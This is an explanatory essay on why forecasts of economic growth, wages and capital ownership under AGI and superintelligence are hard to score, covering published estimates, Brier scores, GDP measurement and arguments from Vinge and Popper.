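# Forecasting the economy after superintelligence: why the forecasts are hard to evaluate and how to weigh them against near-term data

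## What do forecasts of an economy with superintelligence claim?

Economists, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have published many estimates of how artificial intelligence will affect economic growth. Most cover roughly the next ten years and assume systems not very different from those people already use. A smaller group concerns a more distant economy in which machines outperform people at nearly all work, and considers how fast output would grow, what would happen to wages and who would own the proceeds. The estimates run from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to 30 percent a year or more. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but a good part comes from comparing numbers that measure different things, over different years, on different assumptions.

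### Terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Definitions of both terms vary. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) calls a system AGI if it can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, and superintelligent if it surpasses people in virtually all domains. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI more strictly, as the ability of AI systems to perform all the tasks that humans can perform. The difference matters because, in Korinek and Suh's model, the last few tasks that only people can do may keep wages up.

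Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Real GDP growth is the yearly percentage increase in GDP, adjusted for price changes. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that since 1947 American GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year on average, and productivity by about 2 percent. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas put current growth at about 2 percent. World growth has recently averaged about 3 percent.

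Many of the estimates are for productivity rather than GDP. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises only when an economy produces more from the same inputs. A rise in TFP usually attracts new investment, so GDP rises by more than TFP.

Explosive growth is growth about ten times faster than today's, the multiple used in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). That works out to 20 percent a year from the American rate or 30 percent from the world rate, so people who write questions for forecasters tend to fix a number instead. The tournament question and the bet discussed below both use 15 percent.

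### Growth rates as levels

Few people can compound growth rates in their heads, so Moll and Imas advise first deciding how much richer the economy will be in 15 years and then working out the annual rate. If output grows at a rate g for T years, it multiplies by (1 + g)^T, so an M-fold rise requires a rate of M^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent. The other rows here use the same formula.

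| Yearly growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Growth of 30 percent a year would make a country about fifty times richer by 2041, but someone who finds that growth rate plausible may find the outcome absurd. Moll and Imas add that growth will not jump overnight, so reaching any given level by a set date requires faster growth later. If growth stays at 2 percent for five years, doubling the economy by year 15 requires 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent.

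### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any single year before 2100. According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's began and ended at 25 percent.

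A conditional forecast is about what will happen if another event happens first. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs wrote in 2023 that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year over the ten years following widespread adoption by businesses. They give no date for that adoption, but they note that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. If generative AI follows that pattern, the ten years would begin in the 2040s. Briggs and Kodnani give a central figure and no probability, which is common among economists and makes their claim less precise than the tournament answers.

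A scenario is a worked-out possible future with no probability attached. Korinek and Suh simulate four. They based the dates for the two that end in AGI on a May 2023 guess by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. In the "baseline AGI scenario," machines can do every task within 20 years, and growth settles at 18 percent a year.

### The range of claims

The November 2025 version of *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen of these estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, and the extra growth per year that each implies. Twelve imply 2.8 percentage points or less, and the other two imply 18 and 30.

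*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate in economics, is near the bottom of the range. A forecast by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is somewhat higher (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024). GATE, a simulation of AI investment, automation and growth built at the research group Epoch AI, is at the top (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, *GATE*, 2025).

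People in the AI industry have also made large claims outside the academic literature. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the decade ahead could see growth of 30 percent a year or more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, spoke in 2026 of about 10 to 15 percent. Moll and Imas quote both men, as well as a post by Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas about "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100 percent a year.

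| Author | Date | Horizon | Variable | Number | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | US total factor productivity | +0.71% in total, about 0.07 points a year | AI affects 4.6% of tasks in that time |
| OECD | 2024 | Ten years | US total factor productivity growth | +0.25 to 0.6 points a year | AI cuts costs by 30% in the tasks where firms use it |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Ten years from adoption | US labour productivity growth | Just under +1.5 points a year | Businesses adopt generative AI widely |
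| Moll and Imas | 2026 | 10 to 15 years | GDP growth, advanced economies | 4 to 5% a year | A "baseline"; they say they are not forecasting |
| Amodei | 2026 | No year in the version Moll and Imas give | GDP growth | 10 to 15% a year | Stated as something AI "could" do |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | Steady state after wages collapse | Output growth | 18% a year | Machines can do every task within 20 years |
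| Epoch AI | 2025 | The period of automation | World output growth | 30% a year in Cunningham's list; 6 to 60% in Epoch's own summary | Every task yields in the end to enough computing power |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | The decade ahead | Economic growth | 30% a year and beyond | AGI by about 2027, superintelligence soon after |

Several of these numbers mean something different in their original sources. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is the total growth rate. Their business-as-usual scenario already grows at about 2 percent, so the extra growth is about 16 points, not the 18 that Cunningham lists. The 18 percent follows directly from the model's parameters. Long-run growth equals the return on capital (0.5) minus depreciation (0.1) and the rate at which people discount the future (0.04), all divided by a measure of risk aversion (2), which gives 0.18. The same equations would give slower growth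 if capital were assumed to be less productive.

Epoch AI also advises against reading its model's results, including the 30 percent figure, as precise quantitative predictions. Its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives a range of growth rates, from 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent while automation proceeds. It concedes that some results are unrealistic, such as the simulated world immediately spending 20 percent of its output on AI development under the default settings. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, who helped build GATE, as saying that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years. In a later essay, *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI is optimistic about growth but only moderately confident.

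The low forecasts are hard to compare mostly because they use different measures and periods. Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a ten-year total for productivity. His published estimate for GDP, which MIT reports, is 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the same ten years, so a writer can accurately quote either figure as his forecast. The Goldman Sachs report also gives a well-known figure of 7 percent, the rise in the level of world GDP over ten years, or about 0.7 percent a year. Its 1.5 points are an annual gain in American productivity.

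Mixing such figures leads to mistakes. The commentary in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu and Korinek, but this divides 18% growth in one year by a 0.71% productivity gain over ten years. If both figures are annual, the ratio is above 200, and even that compares GDP with TFP.

The compendium is best read as a handful of methods applied many times, so its twelve low entries are not twelve separate opinions. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, took their 1.5-point productivity boost from Goldman Sachs and from a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, and calculated its effect on output. The studies for the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund both apply Acemoglu's framework to Europe.

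The list includes two estimates from Korinek, 2.8 points in 2023 and 18 in 2024. He need not have changed his mind, since the earlier essay considered generative AI that makes office workers more productive and the later paper considered machines that can do everything. O'Neill and his co-authors attribute most of the gap between high and low estimates across the literature to the same difference in assumptions. High estimates assume AGI, and often self-improving AI, while low ones consider only the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4, which dates from 2023. If they are right, Acemoglu's figure is hardly evidence about an economy with superintelligence, because he was not estimating one.

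Most of the high forecasts don't assume superintelligence either. Korinek and Suh's machines do every task, but in the basic model they do it no better than a person would. Aschenbrenner's forecast is the only one in the table that explicitly includes superintelligence as a step toward its figure.

### The next fifteen years and the economy afterwards

Forecasts of an economy with superintelligence often combine two claims, and a reader can accept either one without the other. The first is that an economy in which machines can do all the work would grow very fast. The second is that such growth will arrive within five to fifteen years.

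Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and stress that standard growth theory does not cap growth at 10 percent. They claim only that rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they point out that even Anthropic's own economic scenarios reach double digits only in the one labelled "extreme". They decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so they could be right about the 2030s while Korinek and Suh are right about the end state.

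A forecast of explosive growth by 2035 therefore requires, beyond a model of the end state, that AI can soon do the work, that firms use it across the whole economy, and that investment reaches the necessary scale. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner 2024) does give dates, arguing from trends in computing power and algorithms that AGI may come by 2027, with superintelligence shortly after. Aschenbrenner's 30 percent figure depends on those dates and on the economy responding within a few years of them. Evidence about the speed of AI progress helps in judging the dates but is of little help in judging the economy's response.

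Claims about wages and ownership mostly concern the later period and are easy to quote without their conditions. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise roughly in step with output, at about 2 percent a year. In the 20-year AGI scenario, they rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year AGI scenario, they collapse after about three years. In the remaining scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they begin to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

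In scenarios where full automation arrives, a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same task, and as machines multiply, nearly all income goes to their owners. Cunningham says wages fall by about 85 percent. The settings that Korinek and Suh publish imply a fall of about 64 percent, from a starting wage of about 1.40 units to a final one of 0.50. For the fall to reach 85 percent, wages would first have to more than double, but in the baseline they rise only slightly.

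### How an ordinary forecast is checked

A forecast resolves when people can judge it right or wrong by an agreed rule. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain on Tuesday, for example, needs a rule for what counts as rain, such as at least 0.2 millimetres in the gauge at the city airport between one midnight and the next. The forecast then resolves at the end of Tuesday, and a drizzle that leaves the gauge dry counts as no rain. Moll and Imas report a bet on growth with the same sort of rule, that American real GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

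The usual score is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who said 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day always scores 0.25 and gives no useful information.

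A single day is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event given a 70 percent chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Evaluating a forecaster takes many days, and part of the test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose it rains on 14 of 20 days, and forecaster A gives a 70 percent chance every evening. A is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.21. Forecaster B says 90 percent on ten evenings, and it rains after nine of them. On the other ten, B says 50 percent, and it rains after five. B is just as well calibrated but has a lower average error, 0.17, because B can distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is uncertain.

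Forecasters also get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, whatever it is. A forecaster who believes 70 percent but says 90 to sound decisive has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 for saying 70.

A conditional forecast is scored only when its condition is met. Scorers set aside "If the wind turns west, there is an 80 percent chance of rain" on days when the wind doesn't turn west, however good or bad the reasoning behind it was.

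## Why can these forecasts not be scored like ordinary ones?

People who forecast an economy with superintelligence have none of the advantages of a rain forecaster, who learns the result by the next evening, reads it from a gauge that everyone accepts, and can try again the day after. These three problems are independent of one another, so agreeing on a definition of AGI, for example, would not shorten the wait for results.

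### Late answers and missing ones

The tournament question on growth above 15 percent, which forecasters answered in 2022, stays open until 2100. A single year of such growth would resolve it as "yes" early, but it cannot resolve as "no" until the last growth figures of the century are in. Most forecasters who gave low probabilities will therefore die before they could be shown to be right. They also cannot learn from the results and improve, as weather forecasters do.

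A conditional forecast may never be tested, because its condition may not hold. Korinek described one of his own forecasts in Clearer Thinking's interview *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026). Shortly after GPT-4 came out, he and his co-authors predicted that it would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth for a decade, enough to leave GDP about 16 percent higher. Three years later he spoke of "a completely different situation", with AI probably close to improving itself and double-digit growth possible. Checking his figure against the data in 2033 would mean comparing a forecast about the AI of 2023 with an economy that runs on much stronger AI. Higher growth than he predicted would not show that he was wrong, and a match might be luck.

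These forecasts are also hard to score because AGI has no single agreed definition. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) treats generality, performance and autonomy as separate properties that a system can have to different degrees, and uses "post-AGI" for a class of scenarios with no date attached. Suppose that by 2035 a system does most office work better than people do but needs a person to approve its decisions and cannot clean a kitchen. It would meet one common definition of AGI, which requires matching humans at most cognitive work, but not Korinek and Suh's, which requires matching them at every task. A forecaster who had given AGI by 2035 a 60 percent chance would get a Brier score of 0.16 under the first definition and 0.36 under the second. Agreeing in advance on a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived would prevent this. People who write tournament questions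 supply such a rule, but economists who publish scenarios seldom do.

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about the economy can also change what they predict, because governments and investors act on them. The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, suggests that legislators who disagree about AI might still agree now on a basic income that only starts to grow if capital's share of income passes, say, 80 percent. If they did so because someone had forecast that the owners of machines would end up with nearly everything, the forecast might fail because people believed it. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, for instance when people who expect an AI boom invest heavily in AI.

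### One event, two forecasters

The world economy will either take off this century or not, so there will be only one outcome to score. If the tournament's two median answers, 2.5 percent from the superforecasters and 25 percent from the AI experts, came from two people, we could use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly that outcome suggested one was the better judge. This is the probability one person gave to what actually happened divided by the probability the other gave to it.

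The lower forecaster gave explosive growth a 2.5 percent chance, and the higher one gave it 25 percent. If explosive growth never comes, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by 1.3 to 1 (0.975/0.75), so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the lower forecaster a 57 percent chance of being right. If it does come, the evidence favours the higher forecaster by 10 to 1 (0.25/0.025), and the same person would give the higher forecaster a 91 percent chance.

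Both forecasters think the more likely outcome is no explosion, and we would learn almost nothing from it. If the true chance is 25 percent, the result will still mildly favor the wrong forecaster three times in four. Brier scores make the difference look more decisive than it is. With no explosion, the lower forecaster scores 0.0006 and the higher one 0.0625, which is a hundred times worse, but the higher forecaster expected to lose that comparison most of the time.

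More questions would help tell the two forecasters apart. If they had given the same pair of probabilities on nine unrelated events and none had happened, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 10.6 to 1. Daily rain forecasts provide nine chances to compare forecasters in nine days.

### What a growth figure measures

Those ratios assume that everyone will at least agree whether growth passed 15 percent. For an economy with very cheap machine output, they may not. Adjusting GDP for price changes means comparing quantities, and since nobody can add haircuts to computing directly, statisticians value both in dollars and have to decide which year's prices to use. The choice usually matters little. It matters a great deal when something becomes nearly free, as in this invented economy with two products:

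| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 100 at $9 each | 102 at $9 each |
| Units of computing | 100 at $1 each | 10,000 at 1 cent each |
| Total spending | $1,000 | $1,018 |

At year 1 prices, output rises from $1,000 to $10,918, or 992 percent. At year 2 prices, the first year's computing is worth only $1, so that year's output is worth $901 and growth is 13 percent. The quantities of haircuts and computing are the same in both calculations. A forecast of at least 15 percent growth, or at least 30 percent, is right at year 1 prices and wrong at year 2 prices. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which here gives growth of 251 percent.

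They also update the prices every year and link the yearly results, a method called chain-weighting. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, adopted it in the 1990s because growth estimates had come to depend heavily on the choice of base year. The bureau blamed this on the "spectacular fall in computer prices" in a 1995 article, which a reader quotes in a comment on John Wentworth's post *What do GDP growth curves really mean?*

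AI is now an extreme case of how measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, put the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025 and its quality-adjusted growth at roughly 2,600 percent a year. Another year of such growth, valued at 2025 prices, would add about $6.5 trillion, more than a fifth of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP. Valued at the next year's prices, with spending on AI unchanged, it would add less than 1 percent to GDP.

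Chain-weighting deals with stale prices, but it makes measured growth depend on how people divide their spending, because each year's growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. Trammell describes an economy with one good, whose output grows 2 percent a year until a breakthrough automates its production and makes a second good possible. For about 14 years, productivity in both rises 30 percent a year, and people put the entire gain into the second good because they have enough of the first. Then productivity in the first good begins to double every year while productivity in the second stays flat. People now buy twice as much of the first good each year, but it accounts for only 1/67 of their spending, so GDP grows by 100/67, or about 1.5 percent. That is slower than before the breakthrough, although everyone is far better off. If nobody had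 invented the second good, measured growth would be 100 percent.

Two economies that produce identical things can have different real GDP if they developed differently. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy where food output grows 5 percent a year and someone invents string quartets, whose output grows 1 percent. As people fill up on food, they spend more of their money on quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1. If the musicians then stop playing, people have exactly the food they would have had anyway, but real GDP is lower than if quartets had never been invented.

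Going back to a fixed year's prices does not solve the problem. Jess Riedel, in a comment on the 2025 post, notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that factories now make almost a sextillion a year. At 1949 prices, transistors alone would be worth around 10^24 dollars a year, some ten billion times what the world produces. Riedel also thinks that Trammell's slow growth comes from the tastes he assumed and has little to do with automation. As long as some people have wants that never run out, Riedel expects advanced AI to bring fast growth. Trammell himself does not regard his examples as a strong reason to expect slow growth, but they show that technical abundance and measured GDP are only loosely linked, which is enough to make the forecasts hard to score.

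A forecast of "30 percent growth" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster says how to weight the goods, and over decades it also depends on a guess about what people will want. A forecaster could correctly predict that AI will transform daily life and still lose a bet on GDP. After 25 years of 30 percent growth, real GDP would be about 700 times today's, a bigger gap than the one between subsistence and a middle-class life now, and Trammell admits he has no idea what people's preferences will be at that level. The middle 50 percent of his own estimate for peak growth under full automation runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

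The official data also have gaps. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026), from Epoch AI, estimates that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. An error of 0.3 points matters little for a forecast of 30 percent growth, but it is about four times the extra annual productivity growth that Acemoglu forecast, which was about 0.07 points.

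### *Capital in the 22nd Century*, clause by clause

Nearly all of these obstacles appear in one widely discussed essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). It starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers earn more. Economists describe this as an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Once machines can replace workers, they argue, this correction stops and the owners' share of income climbs toward 100 percent.

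The conclusion depends on several conditions. Machines must be able to supply every good or a close substitute for it, and capital must be abundant. Governments must not redistribute on a large scale. Wars and spendthrift heirs must no longer break up fortunes as they used to, and the rich must not become philanthropic to an unprecedented degree. For inequality to keep rising without limit, some people must also keep saving more than others or earning more on what they save. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when any of this will happen. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers imply a 25 percent chance that machines will be able to automate all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100.

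Their predictions under those conditions vary a good deal in how far anyone could check them. Several use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

| Prediction | Position today | When anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Large private investors keep getting access to returns that the public cannot | Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% | Every year |
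| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Historically 20 to 40% in rich countries | The direction, any year; the end point, only long after full automation |
| Income inequality reaches a Gini of about 0.95, or goes higher | 0.42 in the United States; the highest on record anywhere is 0.63 | Some years after full automation |
| Poor countries stop catching up with rich ones | On average they have grown faster for about 75 years | Perhaps a decade or two after full automation |
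| The richest and most patient investors come to own nearly everything | No comparable figure | At no date |

The figures about the present can be checked in the ordinary way, and one has already changed. Trammell and Patel first gave the Gini for American wealth as 0.83, then cut it to 0.75 on 6 January 2026, eight days after publication, because the bank report they had relied on was no longer online and looked mistaken. But the parts that are easiest to check provide little evidence about full automation. Private firms were gaining ground long before anyone expected machines to do all the work, and they attribute the trend mainly to the growing value of patents, software and other assets that outsiders find hard to price. If the trend continues, they will have been right only about private markets.

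The last row is at the other extreme. Trammell and Patel base that forecast on a mathematical result about investors who balance growth against the risk of ruin. For any fraction of the world's wealth less than the whole, the probability that such investors own at least that much tends to 1 as time goes to infinity. No observation at any given date can refute a claim of that form. If these investors owned only half the world's wealth in 2300, a defender could reply that not enough time had passed.

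### The replies

Most of the hostile replies disputed the assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that the conclusion follows from assumptions that Trammell and Patel left unstated, and calls this "basic math". People must survive, remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their investments, and the law must protect private property at any scale, up to whole galaxies. He finds these assumptions absurd. He argues that AIs will be the best investors and end up with all property if they are allowed to own it, and that the economy will struggle to function if they aren't. He also quotes the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects the human share of capital to go to zero. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson similarly found it odd that AI would gain such fantastic powers yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025.

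If these critics are right, Trammell and Patel's forecast will still never get a bad score, because its conditions won't have been met. Scorers will set it aside, as they would a forecast of rain if the wind is from the west when no west wind blows.

Trammell (2026) has since reopened another condition himself, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* He considers what happens if people like some things, such as concerts, better when a person does them. He supposes that each person's wellbeing is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work each person enjoys. Machine goods can provide ten times as much wellbeing as human work, and people could live well with no human work. But machine goods multiply while the number of workers doesn't, and each extra unit of K soon becomes worth almost nothing. With L fixed at 1, workers receive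 about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, about half when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

Trammell doubts that this will happen. Beaches, clear flight paths and newly invented goods will also be scarce and will compete for the same money, and going to a concert will mean giving up an evening of far better machine-made entertainment. He still expects labour's share of income to fall toward zero in the long run. If he is wrong, that would again not refute the essay's forecast, because a world where most income goes to musicians has not automated everything in the sense he and Patel require.

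The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that machines may come to replace workers easily and attacks the inference. Easy replacement makes the owners' share rise, but the share can stop at 60 or 70 percent. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, it approaches 100 percent only if capital grows without limit. For that, one more machine must always earn more than it loses in value each year plus what savers demand for waiting, however many machines already exist. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5 percent. He thinks rapid progress would make machines obsolete quickly, so that they might lose 30 percent of their value a year, and the hurdle would then be about 33 percent for ever. (He also argues that a tax on capital would end up lowering wages, which concerns the remedy and leaves the forecast alone.)

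A hurdle of 33 percent is not very high if robots can build robots. In his post on GDP, Trammell notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and treats that as a lower bound on what machines could eventually do. Albrecht's point about "for ever" is stronger, because land and energy run out. Trammell and Patel partly concede this when they write that natural resources will presumably take all income once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. But that would leave workers with nothing as well.

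Formal work supports Albrecht's general point. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) models an economy in which automation approaches every task, and derives a condition that determines whether all income goes to the owners of capital. Full automation alone does not guarantee that outcome. This sort of objection could lead to a bad score for the essay, because Trammell and Patel would be wrong if every condition held and labour's share settled at 30 percent.

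Even so, Trammell and Patel have changed the conditions since publication. On 9 January 2026, the day after Albrecht's reply, they added a definition of full automation that requires capital to be abundant, so part of what he disputes is now a condition of the forecast instead of an inference from its conditions. Authors often clarify essays this way, but the organisers of a forecasting tournament fix the wording before anyone answers.

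## Is an economy with superintelligence unknowable?

A forecast that nobody can score may still rest on good reasons, but arguments from several writers cast doubt on whether such reasons exist for an economy with superintelligence. These writers think nobody can know what happens once machines think better than people do, or once events depend on discoveries not yet made. Most of them were not writing about economic growth. Vernor Vinge was writing about minds, Karl Popper about Marx, and Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes about why businesspeople and investors behave as they do. Tyler Cowen, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were arguing about whether AI might kill everyone.

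Their arguments need care when applied to economics, because they may rule out detailed claims about a distant economy without ruling out broad ones. If they rule out every claim, they also rule out the forecast that growth will stay near 2 percent a year, with wages rising alongside it. That forecast gives a growth rate for every year of the century, though people easily mistake it for having no forecast.

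### Minds beyond ours

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the best-known argument. He was a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, and he wrote the paper for a NASA symposium. In outline, he argued:

1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will drive progress, and will build still more intelligent minds in less time.
3. The world they make will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from other animals.
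4. At that point, which he called the Singularity, people must therefore discard their models of the world.

Science-fiction writers, he thought, had already run into "an opaque wall across the future".

The third step depends on more than machines thinking faster. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The machines in most economic models are neither. Korinek and Suh's only match people, so they amount to an enormous and very cheap human workforce. That model may be wrong, but readers can follow it without imagining an alien mind. Vinge's wall is a problem for forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's, which include superintelligence.

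Vinge himself predicted much about the period before superintelligence and some of what would follow. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He thought machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs until technological unemployment finally arrived. He also used ordinary economic reasoning about incentives to predict that bans would fail, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage.

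Vinge later narrowed his argument in a mailing-list debate, collected as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He wrote that superhuman intelligence was plausible and would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which is a difference of degree. He enjoyed speculating about the result, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so, and he ranked the possibilities. He put second the possibility that no Singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

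His argument therefore allows for a future in which superhuman minds never arrive and growth continues as before. If they do arrive, the models people must discard include the assumption of 2 percent growth.

Hal Finney, another participant in the debate, disputed the comparison with animals. Insects understand nothing about people, he wrote, but their instincts include a rough model of the world that often works on us. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches thrive around us. People might likewise predict posthuman behaviour at the level of detail they care about. But Finney's examples are all species that survived. The dodo also had a model of the world, formed on an island without large predators, and that model failed when sailors landed. Finney's reply shows that a less intelligent creature can predict a more intelligent one, but it gives no reason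 to expect the prediction to succeed the first time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, made a sharper reply in essays from 2008. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent cannot predict the opponent's moves, because if he could, he would be just as strong. But he can predict that he will lose. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points. This calculation uses only the two ratings and doesn't require predicting any moves.

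Economists rely on the same kind of reasoning. Someone who doesn't know how professional traders make decisions can still be fairly sure that they have already taken any easy profits. Similarly, if superintelligent firms want profit and compete for it, they won't keep using an expensive method when a cheaper one is available, however strange the cheaper one looks.

The chess prediction depends not only on skill but also on fixed rules, two players who both want to win, and a record of their past games. In an economy, the rules include property and tax law, which a clever enough player may be able to change. Nor does anyone know what superintelligent systems would want. Yudkowsky's reply therefore supports predictions about agents whose aims we know, acting under fixed rules, but it is much less help in predicting who will end up owning everything.

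### Knowledge we do not have yet

Popper, a philosopher of science, aimed at a wider target in *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the search for laws of history that would let people prophesy its course, and Marx was his main example. He had formed the main arguments by 1935 and then thought historicism only a poor method. In the preface of 1957, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted it on strictly logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, reproduces the five steps:

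1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism therefore collapses.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper's short defence of it is that we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow, since anyone who predicted the content of a discovery would already have made it. He considered this convincing, though not a proof, and offered a formal proof elsewhere. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun food because he couldn't know what people would later learn about farming. Marx's case is different, because publishing his account of how capitalism would fall showed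 capitalists what to fix.

The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 3. Nobody can predict the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that discoveries will come and roughly how they will affect a price. An engineer in 1990 could have predicted that computer memory would be far cheaper by 2000 without knowing how manufacturers would manage it. Popper would have called this a trend and warned, fairly, that trends last only as long as their causes do. Still, the argument applies more strongly to claims that depend on particular inventions, such as what people will buy in 2100, than to claims that depend only on machines becoming cheap.

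Superintelligence makes Popper's argument stronger. McDonough reads him as allowing some confidence about the effect of an economic stimulus over a few years, but not over ten and certainly not over fifty. If AI made research ten times faster, five years would contain as much discovery as fifty do now, so forecasting five years ahead would be as hard as forecasting fifty years ahead is today.

Popper's argument exempts predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The Mises Institute contrasts this permitted kind, "if you want A, do B", with "A will happen". Korinek and Suh work out what follows if machines can do every task, so their results are of the permitted kind. But the exemption covers them only in part, because Popper expected people to test such predictions by doing B and watching for A, and no government can fully automate an economy to see what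 happens to wages.

Popper's criticism does apply to some forecasters. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends more on rival views of history than on technical facts. They call people who consider the transformation inevitable "strong transformationalists". Their main example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "Law of Accelerating Returns" covers history from the Big Bang to a predicted merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. If Popper is right, no such law exists. They class the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a "weak" transformationalist because he calls the outcome likely, on the conditions that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

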